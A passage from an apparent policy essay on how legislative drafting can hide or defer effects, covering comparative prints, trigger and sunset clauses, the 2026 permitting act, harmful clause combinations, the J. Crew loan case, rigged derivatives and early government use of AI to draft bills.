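The standard defense against small edits is to print the old law and the new one together, with the changes marked. The US House of Representatives has required this since 1929 under the Ramseyer rule. As written in the House's *Rules of The House of Representatives of The United States*, the rule requires a committee that reports a bill to amend a statute to supply "a comparative print" of the bill and the part of the statute it would amend. The rule first applied to committee reports, and a newer one, which Budget Counsel describes in *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*, extended comparative prints to bills on the House floor. Enforcement is fairly relaxed. The House's *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 4, Chapters 15* records that Speakers have rejected objections where a committee had "substantially complied".

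A comparison works best on deletions like the one in Wisconsin, where the whole change is in the marked words. Even there, a reader also needs a clean copy, because the year 2425 is hard to see among the crossed-out digits.

In the Estonian case, a comparison of the old and new text would have marked one new word beside a new percentage, and most readers would have been looking at the percentage. To see that casino games no longer had a tax rate, a reader also needed the clause that listed games of chance as taxable. The comparison would have omitted that clause because it was unchanged.

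Changes to definitions are even harder to catch. For the invented amendment on 48 hours of silence, the comparison would show only one phrase added to a list of definitions. It would not show the rules that let agents make commitments once a person has "accepted" them, because the wording of those rules would not change.

Sometimes a comparison of the old and new text has nothing to mark. If the Estonian committee had forgotten to add the new lottery to the older clause, a comparison would correctly have shown that clause as unchanged. A drafter can also override old text without amending it by writing a new, freestanding clause that begins "notwithstanding any other rule". The Ramseyer rule would not cover a bill that only adds such a clause, because it applies only to bills that repeal or amend a statute.

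A fuller comparison would also print every clause that uses a changed term and every clause linked to a changed clause by a cross-reference in either direction. In Estonia, this would have put the list of taxable games next to the faulty rate. It would not have caught the forgotten lottery reference, which pointed to nothing new, unless it also included references to neighboring items in the same list. For a term as common as "accepted", it might print dozens of rules, and somebody would still have to work out what had changed in each.

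## Provisions that take effect years later or when a condition is met

Even a comparison that prints every affected clause may not show when the effects will occur. A drafter can postpone an effect by setting a later date, tying it to an event, fixing an amount that inflation will erode, or making a decision hard for later officials to undo. Legislators used each of these methods openly in the cases below, so the cases show how deferral works and how much people overlook even when nobody hides it.

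### A fixed date: research costs from 2022

US companies could previously deduct research spending from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. The 2017 tax act changed this for tax years beginning after December 31, 2021. Companies then had to amortize domestic research costs, spreading the deduction over five years, starting halfway through the year they spent the money.

Suppose a company spends 100 on research every year. Under the old rule it deducted 100 a year. Under the new rule it deducts 10 in the first year, then 30, 50, 70 and 90, and 100 in the sixth. This raises its taxable income by a total of 250 over the first five years. After that the rule adds nothing as long as spending stays level. The effect could be serious for a young company. One with revenue of 100 and research costs of 100 in 2022 would have made no profit but owed tax on 90.

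The five years of higher tax bills, 2022 to 2026, all fell within the ten years covered by the official estimate, 2018 to 2027. Congress could therefore count the revenue gain, which the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated at about $120 billion, toward the cost of the act's tax cuts, although no company would pay until four years after the vote.

The date was public in the text of the 2017 law and the revenue in the published estimate, but many people in business and Congress expected a repeal before 2022. Congress didn't repeal the rule in time. In January 2024 the House voted 357–70 for a bill that would have suspended it, but the Senate blocked the bill. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored the immediate deduction for domestic research from 2025 and let small companies claim it retroactively to 2022.

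### A condition: abortion laws tied to Roe v. Wade

In 2005 South Dakota passed a law making it a crime to perform an abortion except to save the woman's life. The state could not enforce the ban under *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, so the legislature wrote the law to take effect when the Court recognized the states' authority to prohibit abortion at all stages of pregnancy. The Court did so on June 24, 2022, and the ban took effect that day, 17 years after the vote. By then 13 states had "trigger laws" of this kind.

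Legislators stated the purpose of these laws openly, and anyone who followed the debate knew what would happen if *Roe* were overturned. It was easier to miss how the wording of each condition affected when the law took effect. Texas's 2021 law was to begin 30 days after the Court issued its judgment, a formal document that came about a month after the opinion, so the Texas ban started on August 25. Mississippi's law required the state attorney general to certify that the condition had been met, which gave one official some control over the date.

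Legislators also have less reason to test the details of a law that may never take effect. Tennessee's 2019 abortion trigger law had no exception for medical emergencies. A doctor facing charges had to prove at trial that the abortion had been necessary to prevent the patient's death or serious injury. The law took effect in August 2022, and the following spring the legislature replaced that defense with an exception. This suggests that legislators examined some of the details only once the law applied to real patients, although some legislators in 2019 may have wanted the stricter version.

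### Gradual change: a threshold that ignores inflation

In 1983 Congress decided to tax part of the Social Security benefits of retirees with incomes above $25,000, or $32,000 for a married couple. It did not index these thresholds to inflation. By 2025 US prices had roughly tripled, so $25,000 bought about as much as $8,000 had when the tax began. Fewer than one in ten recipients owed the tax at first, and about half do now, though Congress never voted to lower the thresholds.

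A reader could have seen this coming in 1983. Congress had already decided to index the income tax brackets, so anyone who compared the two could have noticed the lack of any adjustment here. Social Security's actuaries also project its finances over 75 years, and revenue from the tax counted toward closing the long-term shortfall. In most areas of law, nobody makes projections that long. If the rules for AI agents capped compensation for an injured non-principal at $10,000, the cap would be worth about $5,000 after 23 years of 3 percent inflation, and no amendment would have drawn attention to the change.

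### Lock-in: the 2026 permitting act

Some provisions matter most when later officials try to reverse a decision and find that they can't, such as one in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a 488-page overhaul of how the US government approves infrastructure. President Trump signed the act on December 3, 2026, after votes of 62–33 in the Senate and 249–176 in the House, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Trump Signs Permitting Reform Law Introducing New Protections for US Offshore Wind* (2026).

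Section 1401 of the act bars federal agencies from revoking, suspending or materially altering permits in effect on or after November 6, 2026, for projects with non-federal sponsors. Agencies also may not otherwise interfere with a project that has all its federal permits. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* lists six exceptions: a court order, a serious breach by the permit holder, fraud in obtaining the permit, urgent harm shown by new information, a request from the holder, and action under applicable law. In court, the agency must prove that an exception applies. If it fails, the holder gets the permit back and recovers costs of the delay. An agency that acted in bad faith owes a further 25 to 50 percent of what the developer has spent.

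Supporters point out that presidents of both parties have canceled approved projects. The Cato Institute (2026) cites Biden's reversal on the Keystone XL oil pipeline and Trump's on the Lava Ridge wind project, and argues that the risk of such reversals raises energy prices for consumers. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on all five large offshore wind projects then under construction, and the developers needed court orders to resume. In *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026), the Institute for Progress asked why the party out of power would vote for a permitting deal if the president could cancel its favored projects afterward. Gilbert's legislators faced the same problem when they traded votes across separate bills. On this view, the parties could reach a deal only if it included some lock-in.

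Critics worry about permits that agencies should never have granted. Justin Pidot, a law professor at the University of Arizona, imagined an outgoing administration that issues a thousand permits on January 1 without following the right process. In Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*, he said the next administration could not undo them, even if it believed they were illegal. A court still could, since a court order is one of the exceptions. But opponents would have to sue within 150 days, the act's limit on challenges to permitting decisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The Cato Institute, which supports the change, adds that courts could not halt construction solely because an agency had violated the main environmental review law.

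The effect of section 1401 may depend largely on its exception for applicable law. National Law Review describes the exception as covering action taken "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", and an agency can nearly always cite some law when it revokes a permit. offshoreWIND.biz describes it as covering action that the law requires, which is much narrower. Section 1401 might barely restrain a determined president under the broad reading, but it might protect even Pidot's last-minute permits under the narrow one. Pidot thought the exceptions looked narrow but said it was unclear how courts would interpret them.

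Nobody hid the lock-in from Congress. At a hearing in January, Republican senators called for protecting approved projects (Baird Maritime, *US Senate environment committee says approved energy projects should not be halted*). In April, House members from both parties introduced a bill based on the same idea. In *Bipartisan House lawmakers unveil permit certainty bill*, Brugger (2026) called that idea a central issue in the negotiations. More than 100 law scholars also wrote to congressional leaders about the provisions of the final bill that they considered most harmful.

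People had much less time to examine the bill's wording than to debate permitting reform in general. The sponsors released the text on September 30, about nine weeks before the House vote. The Senate held no hearings on the bill itself, and the House allowed no floor amendments. Xan Fishman of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, told Texas Public Radio that Congress had debated permitting reform for over a decade and that nobody had simply "airdropped" the bill in. His point answers the charge that the bill came as a surprise, but people could not have learned from that debate how a particular exception would be worded.

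The September version protected permits in effect on or after September 16, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026). A later version moved the date to November 6, which removed protection from any permit that expired or that an agency revoked between those dates.

Section 1402 lets developers sue if agencies deny or delay permits for their type of project much more often than in the past, a test that looks fair but can weaken with time. The September version defined the past as an average of the most recent five years, according to Grist's *Congress has a plan to stop Trump's attack on offshore wind*. Matthew Littleton, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Grist that four years of obstruction under Trump would therefore become part of the standard for judging later obstruction.

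If agencies normally block 10 percent of wind applications and then block 80 percent for four years, the five-year average rises to 66 percent, and a president who keeps blocking 70 percent barely exceeds it. The same calculation would make it hard for a later president to slow oil and gas permits, because the average would include four years of easy approvals. offshoreWIND.biz says the enacted section uses the "relevant historical record" for each kind of project. Whether Littleton's problem remains depends on which years that record covers.

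### Why later effects get less scrutiny

People who will lose from a deferred provision often don't know it when the provision passes. In 2017, nobody could consult the founders of a company that would not exist until 2021 about the research rule. A South Dakotan who was 20 when the abortion ban took effect was about three when the legislature passed it. The people who gain, however, may be easy to identify and well organized. Offshore wind developers had just spent months in court over the 2025 stop-work orders and knew what protection was worth to them.

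Uncertainty about who will lose can also make people fairer, because anyone who might end up on either side has a reason to care about both. Every ratifier of the rules for AI agents would be in that position, but the uncertainty helps only if ratifiers think about the later effect.

Official estimates can discourage scrutiny of a delayed provision by leaving out its cost. Estimates for US tax and spending bills usually cover ten years, so a provision that costs 100 a year forever, starting in year 11, adds zero to the estimate. At a 3 percent discount rate, those costs are worth 3,333 at the end of year 10 (100 divided by 0.03). Dividing by 1.03 to the tenth power, about 1.344, gives a present value of about 2,480.

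If the same cost had started in year 1, its present value would have been 3,333. Delaying it by ten years therefore reduces its present value by about a quarter but removes it entirely from the ten-year estimate. Different assumptions change the present value of the delayed cost, but the ten-year estimate remains zero. At a 7 percent discount rate, the present value is about 730. At 3 percent, it is about 1,460 if the cost lasts only 30 years.

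The Byrd rule closes part of this gap by letting senators object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that would increase the deficit after the years the bill covers. But the rule protects only the federal budget, so a cost that falls on households, companies or the non-principals of AI agents could still begin in year 11 without appearing in any official estimate.

### Timelines and longer estimates

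One simple remedy is to publish a timeline of every date and condition in the draft. In Wisconsin, a line reading "ends in 2425" would have been hard to overlook. A timeline for the permitting act might look like this.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| November 6, 2026 | Permits in effect on or after this date qualify for protection under section 1401 |
| June 1, 2027 (180 days after signing) | Developers can begin suing under section 1402 over permits that need no detailed environmental review |
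| September 9, 2027 (280 days after signing) | Developers can begin suing over permits that do need one |
| January 20, 2029 | A new president takes office and inherits the limits on revoking earlier permits |

A computer could extract or calculate the first three rows from the text. The last row is arguably the most important, but it depends on the election calendar, so somebody has to know to add it. Supporters and critics both had this later period in mind. Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Reform Unlocks More Clean Energy Than Trump Blocks* argued that the benefits for clean energy would come mostly after Trump left office. A useful timeline therefore has to list both the dates in the text and the decisions that later officials cannot reverse. For a condition, it should name who decides when it has been met. For a fixed sum, it should give the real value after 10, 20 and 30 years.

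Longer estimates also help, but they still miss any costs after their last year. In the example above, a 20-year estimate would include costs with a present value of about 635 and miss the other 1,845. A drafter could also move the starting date to year 21. Drafters would find it harder to evade a requirement to state the yearly cost once a provision is fully in effect, whenever that is, and whether the cost ever stops. An estimator can report that a cost of 100 a year begins in year 11 without knowing much about the economy of that time, even though forecasts of behavior decades ahead are unreliable.

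### Staged commencement

Ratifiers can also insist that a small part of a change begin early. If the act had required companies to amortize a tenth of their research spending from 2018, they would have felt the effect while it was still new. Similarly, people could count 48 hours of silence as acceptance only for purchases under $50 in the first year, then vote on whether to extend the rule.

The later vote is essential because if the next stage begins automatically, people may discover a problem and still be unable to stop it. When officials choose the date, they may leave a provision unused for decades. Britain's Easter Act of 1928 would fix the date of Easter, but it needs a further order to take effect, and no government has made one.

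Staging works poorly for some forms of deferral. A one-year trial would show almost nothing about the effects of an unindexed threshold, and a law that depends on a court decision has no effects to observe until the decision comes. When a provision locks in its effects, the trial may be irreversible. For example, permits issued during a one-year trial of section 1401 would keep their protection afterward unless the text provided otherwise.

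### Sunset clauses and compulsory review

A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless ratifiers renew it. This reverses the default, under which a law stays in force until enough people vote to repeal it. In principle, a sunset clause forces people to review a provision once they have seen its effects.

Starting in 1976, thirty-six American states passed broad sunset laws, most of them aimed at government agencies. Dissatisfaction with the process left only 22 still using it by 1992. Texas kept its system, which relies on dedicated staff as well as a deadline. An agency there generally faces abolition every 12 years unless the legislature continues it. Before each deadline, the agency reviews itself, a commission with its own staff conducts a separate review, and the public can testify at hearings. The commission usually recommends keeping the agency but nearly always proposes changes.

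An expiry date can do little to expose a provision's effect when many of the reviewers cannot see that effect. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, let investigators demand business records and had an expiry date. From 2006 the government used it, with a secret court's approval, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress extended the section unchanged in 2010 and 2011, while the program was classified and many members did not know about it. Edward Snowden exposed the program in 2013. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress let the section lapse briefly and then passed a law that ended bulk collection. The deadline was not the only pressure on Congress, because an appeals court had ruled against the program a few weeks earlier.

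Renewing an expiring power carries its own risk. The renewal bill can become a must-pass bill, and other clauses can pass with it, as the clause on interim US attorneys did in 2006.

Some sunset clauses have little to do with review. Congress set its 2001 tax cuts to expire after 2010 largely to satisfy the Byrd rule. It extended them for two years, then made most of them permanent in January 2013. It did much the same with the individual tax cuts of 2017, making them permanent in 2025. In each case the expiry date made the original law look cheaper than it turned out to be.

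Ratifiers can require a later review of a provision without setting an expiry date. This puts less pressure on them to decide than an expiry date would, because the provision stays in force if they ignore the findings. However, it is safer when the provision's sudden end would hurt people.

### When a protection expires

A sunset clause can itself be the concealed provision. A drafter who wants to remove a protection can give it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless its supporters act in time, whereas an open repeal would need a majority vote. The drafter can present the clause as a sensible opportunity for review.

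The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons shows how inaction can end a law that many legislators still support. Congress passed the ban in 1994 under an open bargain that it would expire after ten years unless renewed. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun manufacturers from lawsuits. Opponents of the renewal then turned against the whole bill, as did many supporters of gun control, and the Senate defeated it 90–8. The ban expired that September.

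A sunset date can also favor one side. The Federalists passed the Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, and set it to expire at the end of President John Adams's term. As a result, their opponents could not use it against them after winning the next election.

In the hypothetical rules for AI agents, a drafter might restate the ban on deceiving non-principals in clearer language and add that the new section applies "until the next general review". If the new section replaces the old one and the review has no deadline, whoever schedules the review controls when the protection ends. A timeline of the changes therefore has to list what ends as well as what begins.

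One possible safeguard is to let new powers expire automatically but require a vote to end a protection. Ratifiers would then have to decide which provisions count as protections, which can be hard. Section 1401, for example, protects a wind developer against arbitrary cancellation, but it takes a means of protection away from someone living beside a project that an agency approved improperly. A drafter who can label a provision as a power or a protection can also choose whether it expires automatically.

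## Clauses that are harmless alone and consequential together

The whole effect of the invented amendment on 48 hours of silence came from one phrase in one definition, where a suspicious reader could find it. A drafter can get much the same result from three clauses, none of which treats a person's silence as consent. Each clause can pass a careful reading because the effect arises only when the three are combined.

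### Three clauses about delegates

Everything in this example is invented. Suppose the rules for AI agents already forbid an agent to impose a material cost on a person without that person's consent. Some people have a delegate, a person or AI system that deals with other people's agents for them. Delegates can pass on messages, but they need a rule or an instruction before they can do anything more. An amendment of 200 clauses includes these three:

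- Clause A: A registered delegate may consent on behalf of the person it represents, if a rule or that person's instructions direct it to.
- Clause B: From the fifth year after ratification, the registry shall register a public default delegate for anyone who has no delegate.
- Clause C: A default delegate shall accept standard terms offered to the person it represents, unless that person objects within 30 days.

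Each clause has a respectable purpose. Clause A helps people who are ill or busy, clause B gives everyone a representative, and clause C spares the public delegates from weighing millions of routine offers one by one.

In year six, a delivery company wants to route drones over a street at night. The noise is a material cost, so the company's agent needs every resident's consent. For residents who never chose a delegate, the agent sends its standard terms to their default delegates. Thirty days later the delegates accept, which counts as consent from every resident who did nothing.

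| Clauses in force | Position of a resident who does nothing |
|---|---|
| A | Has no delegate, so nobody can consent for them |
| B | Has a default delegate with no power to consent |
| C | Has no delegate, because default delegates do not exist |
| A and B | Has a default delegate that could consent, but nothing directs it to |
| A and C | Has no delegate, because nobody appoints default ones |
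| B and C | Has a default delegate that accepts the terms, but its acceptance is not the resident's consent |
| A, B and C | Counts as having consented |

A reviewer who checked each clause alone and then every pair would correctly report that silent residents were safe. Clauses A and B together might still worry a careful reader, because a delegate nobody chose would have the power to consent, but the harm depends on clause C.

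Deleting any one of the three clauses removes the effect, as does a small edit such as limiting clause A to delegates the person has chosen. The clauses can also be adopted at different times. If clause A had been ratified some years earlier, the new draft would contain only B and C, and a reviewer who looked only at the draft would miss the effect, even after carefully checking how its clauses combine.

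### Counting combinations

A draft with 200 clauses has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 triples. At one minute each, a person would need an afternoon to review the single clauses, about eight working weeks for the pairs and about eleven working years for the triples. If 1,000 clauses of existing law can also play a part, the number of triples with at least one new clause rises to about 121 million. A computer could check them all, but even a low rate of false alarms would make the consequential triple hard to find among those flagged.

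Most of these combinations are irrelevant because most clauses share no term or subject, like a clause on drone noise and one on the registry's office lease. Reviewers can therefore draw a dependency map, which joins two clauses only where one could affect how the other works. If each of the 200 clauses is joined to six others, the map has 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 pairs, or about 3 percent of all possible pairs.

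The saving on triples is even larger. In a connected triple, at least one clause is connected to both of the others. A clause with six neighbors can be the middle of 15 such triples, one for each way of choosing two neighbors from six. That gives at most 3,000 triples, which would take 50 hours to check at a minute each. They would include the invented example, because the register connects A to B and the default delegate connects B to C.

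*Contracts as Systems* (Williams, 2021) describes how to draw such a map for a contract. Each term is a point, and the lines between points can stand for cross-references, shared definitions, interdependent promises, or connections of meaning. Some lines run only one way, since changing a definition affects the clauses that use it but not the reverse. Software can easily find cross-references and definitions. Connections of meaning are harder to find, though Williams cites researchers who have built software to detect unstated links between sections of a civil code. Williams presents the map as a model and leaves mapping a real contract to later research.

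Six neighbors per clause is probably too low an estimate for clauses that use important terms. If 80 of the 200 clauses use the word "consent", that word alone connects 3,160 pairs, five times as many as the whole map was supposed to contain. Leaving out common words would shorten the list, but it would probably also remove the words that matter most to non-principals.

A drafter who knows how reviewers build the map can also avoid shared words. Clauses B and C could call the public delegate a "representative", and a general clause elsewhere could provide that representatives count as registered delegates. The combination would then need four clauses, and a search limited to triples would miss it. Clause C also works because many people ignore notices, which no map of the text shows.

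### J. Crew's trademarks

In 2016 the American clothing retailer J. Crew used several ordinary permissions in a loan agreement to move $250 million of trademarks out of its lenders' reach. The trademarks were collateral, which the lenders could claim if the company did not repay the loan. *J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress* (Ayotte and Scully, 2021) traces the steps through the agreement. The 2014 agreement was more than 87,000 words long, and its section on investments alone had 21 exceptions, 32 cross-references and 44 defined terms.

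The loan agreement divided J. Crew's subsidiaries into three groups. Some had promised to repay the loan. Others, typically foreign ones, had not, but were still "restricted", meaning they had to obey the agreement's limits. "Unrestricted" subsidiaries did not have to repay the loan or obey the limits.

One exception in J. Crew's loan agreement let it invest up to $150 million in restricted subsidiaries that had not promised to repay the loan, and another allowed $100 million of investments of any kind. A third, section 7.02(t), let such a subsidiary invest the "proceeds" of what it had received. J. Crew had its trademarks valued at $347 million and "invested" 72 percent of them, worth $250 million, in a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. That subsidiary passed the 72 percent share to a new unrestricted subsidiary. J. Crew could then use the share to refinance debt that ranked below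 the loan.

The exception in Section 7.02(t) probably had an innocent purpose, which was to let J. Crew invest abroad through its foreign subsidiaries. Before 2017, a US company could owe tax if its foreign subsidiaries backed its debts, so companies kept those subsidiaries out of their loans. Ayotte and Scully think it much more plausible that the drafters never thought of J. Crew's interpretation than that the lenders meant to allow it. If they are right, the combination effect was unintended. Adding the word "cash" before "proceeds" would have prevented it.

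Unlike the three invented clauses, these permissions were not all necessary for the harm. J. Crew needed section 7.02(t) to move anything by this route, but it could still have moved $150 million without the $100 million exception. A reviewer who deletes one clause at a time and checks only whether the harm disappears completely can therefore overlook a clause that increases it.

A dependency map would have shown the connection, since section 7.02(t) cited the other exceptions by number. But the lenders had not thought that "proceeds" could mean trademarks. Ayotte and Badawi's *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* says J. Crew's advisers found the route when the company was in financial trouble and had a strong reason to look.

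After that, others could search for the same pattern. The Business of Fashion reported that Xtract Research, which checks debt documents for investors, had listed 59 companies with similar "trap doors". But repairs came slowly. J. Crew's lenders got section 7.02(t) deleted only as part of a deal that let the company move the remaining 28 percent of the trademarks. They had three days to decide on the offer. Many later agreements by other borrowers had no protection against the maneuver, and companies such as Neiman Marcus and PetSmart found different ways to get similar results.

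Ayotte and Badawi used a simulation to study why such flaws might become more serious as contracts develop. Each simulated contract was a list of 128 instructions for an agent searching a board for investments. A good investment added 10 to the contract's score and a bad one subtracted 40. Over 300 generations, contracts with higher scores were more likely to pass on their terms, with occasional random changes. The contracts improved, partly by allowing more activity. But loosening the most dangerous term also did more damage, because that term was now holding back more activity.

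The simulated contracts changed at random, whereas real drafters can foresee some mistakes, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often flaws arise. Its explanation of why flaws get worse is more persuasive. In J. Crew's case, two limits on dollar amounts capped the loss at $250 million, and Ayotte and Badawi report that analysts considered the same exception more dangerous in high-yield bonds, which usually have no such limits. A new permission for AI agents could likewise make an old flaw more harmful, even if the permission is sensible and perfectly worded.

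### Working backward from the harm

J. Crew's lenders knew what they were afraid of losing, and a reviewer can work backward from a fear like that instead of checking every combination of three clauses. In the invented example, the reviewer asks how someone who does nothing could end up bearing a cost. The existing rule requires consent, so the reviewer checks who can give it (clause A), then who has a delegate (clause B), and then when the delegate accepts (clause C). This takes three steps, but the reviewer must first think of the right harm.

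*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that searches by outcome. The researchers tried it on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. Irish law treated a company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda as foreign for tax purposes. European rules let royalties pass from Ireland to the Netherlands without a tax on the payment, and Dutch law let them continue to Bermuda untaxed.

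The program generated many corporate structures that did the same business in the same countries, then ranked them by profit after tax. The profits fell in sharp steps, though they would have been nearly equal if the law had treated equivalent structures alike. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law. The researchers had chosen which laws to include with this scheme in mind, so the test does not show that the program would find a scheme they didn't already know about.

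Lawmakers, officials and courts in different places each supplied part of the scheme, and no legislature voted on the whole. Even a perfect review of a Dutch bill against all of Dutch law would have missed it. A combined effect could go unnoticed in the same way if separate communities each ratified their own rules for agents that deal with one another.

### Bad assets in a pattern that buyers cannot find

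All these searches are manageable because they involve few clauses. When a harmful pattern involves many items, finding it may be infeasible even for someone who can see all of them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2010) showed this for buyers of financial derivatives, which are contracts whose payouts depend on other assets, such as mortgages.

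In their basic model, a seller holds many classes of similar loans. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, while loans in the other classes default half the time. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The seller packages the loans into derivatives, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. Buyers can see exactly which loans are in each derivative.

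Suppose each derivative contains 400 loans and pays unless more than 230 of them default. Lemons make up 5 percent of all the loans and always default, while the other loans default half the time. If the seller spreads the loans at random, a derivative has about 20 lemons and 210 expected defaults. The actual number typically varies by about 10, so roughly 2 percent of derivatives fail. If the seller instead puts 60 lemons into each of a chosen tenth of the derivatives, those have 230 expected defaults and nearly half of them fail. The others have fewer lemons, and about 1 percent of them fail. The overall failure rate rises to nearly 6 percent, although the total number of lemons is unchanged.

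This rigging shows up in a diagram with a point for every derivative and every loan class, and a line wherever a derivative contains a loan from a class. The rigged derivatives have unusually many lines to the lemon classes, a pattern computer scientists call a dense subgraph. A buyer with unlimited computing power could look for one by checking every group of classes, but 1,000 classes contain about 10⁸⁵ groups of 50, too many to check in practice.

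A buyer might know a shortcut, so the result depends on an assumption that no good one exists. In an honest diagram, each of M derivatives has lines to D of the N classes, chosen at random. In a rigged diagram, the seller picks m derivatives and redirects d of the lines from each into a hidden set of 2n classes. The assumption is that no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram can distinguish the two better than by guessing, under these conditions:

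- Each class contains many loans, so MD is much larger than N.
- The number of redirected lines, d, is around the square root of D.
- The rigged part is not tiny, so m and n grow faster than the square roots of M and N.
- The quantity (md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N, which keeps the rigged part too faint for known methods, such as counting short loops in the diagram.

(The example with 400 loans illustrates the seller's gain. It is not a claim about the size at which detection becomes infeasible.)

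An early objection to the result was that computers often solve problems that theorists classify as hard. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* credits this objection to Mike Trick and replies that the result assumes hardness for typical random diagrams, which are what a seller would produce, rather than for the worst case. The assumption is still unproven, and Arora and colleagues accept that better algorithms would weaken their conclusions.

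The damage is the amount buyers lose to n classes of lemons. If the seller sells the loans directly, the loss is about n. With N classes of loans and M derivatives containing D loans each, honest derivatives reduce the loss to roughly nN/(M√D), while rigged ones increase it to roughly n√(N/M). With four classes for every derivative and 400 loans in each, the loss is about 0.2n if the derivatives are honest and 2n if they are rigged. Derivatives are supposed to protect buyers from a seller's private knowledge, but the rigged ones in this example leave buyers worse off than buying the loans directly.

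Waiting to see which loans default may not expose the rigging. In the basic model every lemon loan defaults, which eventually reveals the lemons. But Arora and colleagues argue that if some good classes perform as badly as some lemons, finding the rigged part can remain infeasible even after all the defaults are known. A contract that fined the seller for rigging would then be hard to enforce.

### How much of this applies to legal text

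Arora and colleagues also give a simpler example that applies directly to law. A derivative could contain a 1,000-digit number and pay out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matched the last digit of one of the number's factors. Whoever made the number by multiplying two large primes would know the factors, but nobody else could find them. A drafter could similarly exempt from a rule any AI agent that presents a factor of a long number printed in a schedule. Ratifiers could read every character without learning who could claim the exemption. But the number would be conspicuous, and they could refuse to approve the rule without an explanation.

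The result about dense subgraphs is harder to apply to statutes. The rigged derivatives are hard to find because honest ones are random too, so a buyer has to distinguish one random arrangement from another. Clauses in a statute are not random, since each cross-reference should have a purpose, and a reviewer can ask the drafter what it is. There is also no standard random statute to use as a baseline for defining a suspicious one. The theorem therefore does not show that a drafter could hide a harmful combination of clauses in an ordinary bill from every feasible search.

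The theorem also concerns diagrams that grow without limit, whereas a bill of 200 clauses is small. Even so, the bill contains about 22 million billion sets of ten clauses, and a computer checking a million sets a second would need some 700 years to get through them. But a combination that needs ten clauses is fragile. If each clause has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving review unchanged, three clauses all survive 73 percent of the time and ten all survive only 35 percent. A drafter can include spare clauses so that the effect survives if one is lost, but each spare gives reviewers another way to discover the effect.

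The closest legal parallel to the derivatives model is a rule that depends on a large table of data. Suppose, in another invented case, that each default delegate accepts terms for everyone it represents unless at least 10 percent of them object, and that a schedule to the rules assigns thousands of neighborhoods to delegates. A drafter who knows which neighborhoods ignore notices could assign them so that objections stay just below 10 percent for as many delegates as possible. This case shares the model's main features of private knowledge, a threshold and many items that look interchangeable. Ratifiers could read the entire schedule and see nothing wrong. Whether detection would be infeasible in the strict sense would depend on the sizes involved and on how an honest drafter would have assigned the neighborhoods.

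Ratifiers can avoid this search by taking the choice away from the drafter. Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted public authority could supply the random numbers for building a portfolio, although they note that real portfolios often have to meet other constraints. They also outline derivatives whose payout a seller could change only by moving many more lemons, which would create a pattern dense enough for known methods to find. For the neighborhoods, a public lottery held after ratification would prevent the drafter from choosing the arrangement.

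## What an AI drafter adds

People drafted the hidden and overlooked clauses in all the real cases so far. By 2026, AI systems were writing early drafts of bills and regulations in several governments. The problems reported so far have been errors and extra work, not concealment.

### AI drafting in 2025 and 2026

Lawyers in the US House's Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* relayed reporting by Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office chatbot-written text. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers spent longer fixing such bills than they would have spent writing them. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or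 a grant. Another person gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from a federal program. Politico knew of no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

Requests rose by 5.7 percent, to 23,239, over the first 13 months of the current Congress. Politico cited a 72 percent rise, but that figure covers only the first 60 days. Neither figure measures how long each request took, so it is unclear how much the workload has grown.

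AI also writes some of the summaries that busy ratifiers read instead of the text. In 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to a defense bill, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalize legislation, but nobody interviewed for the article knew of anyone being disciplined. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, staff who draft with AI reportedly no longer have to learn an issue as deeply. If so, asking a bill's sponsor what a clause does will be less useful.

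ProPublica reported in January 2026 that leaders at the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and added, "We want good enough." At a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the text of the regulation. Staff were supposed to correct the mistakes, but the department had lost more than 100 attorneys in a year. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the same tension across the federal government, which is cutting its workforce while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals.

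In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a broader plan for a new office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the country's laws and speed up legislation by as much as 70 percent. *AI-Generated Law*, an essay published the next month on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, casts doubt on the promised speed because "Drafting is rarely the bottleneck in passing new law." People still have to bargain over what the law will do, even in a small group of monarchs and advisers.

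### Microlegislation

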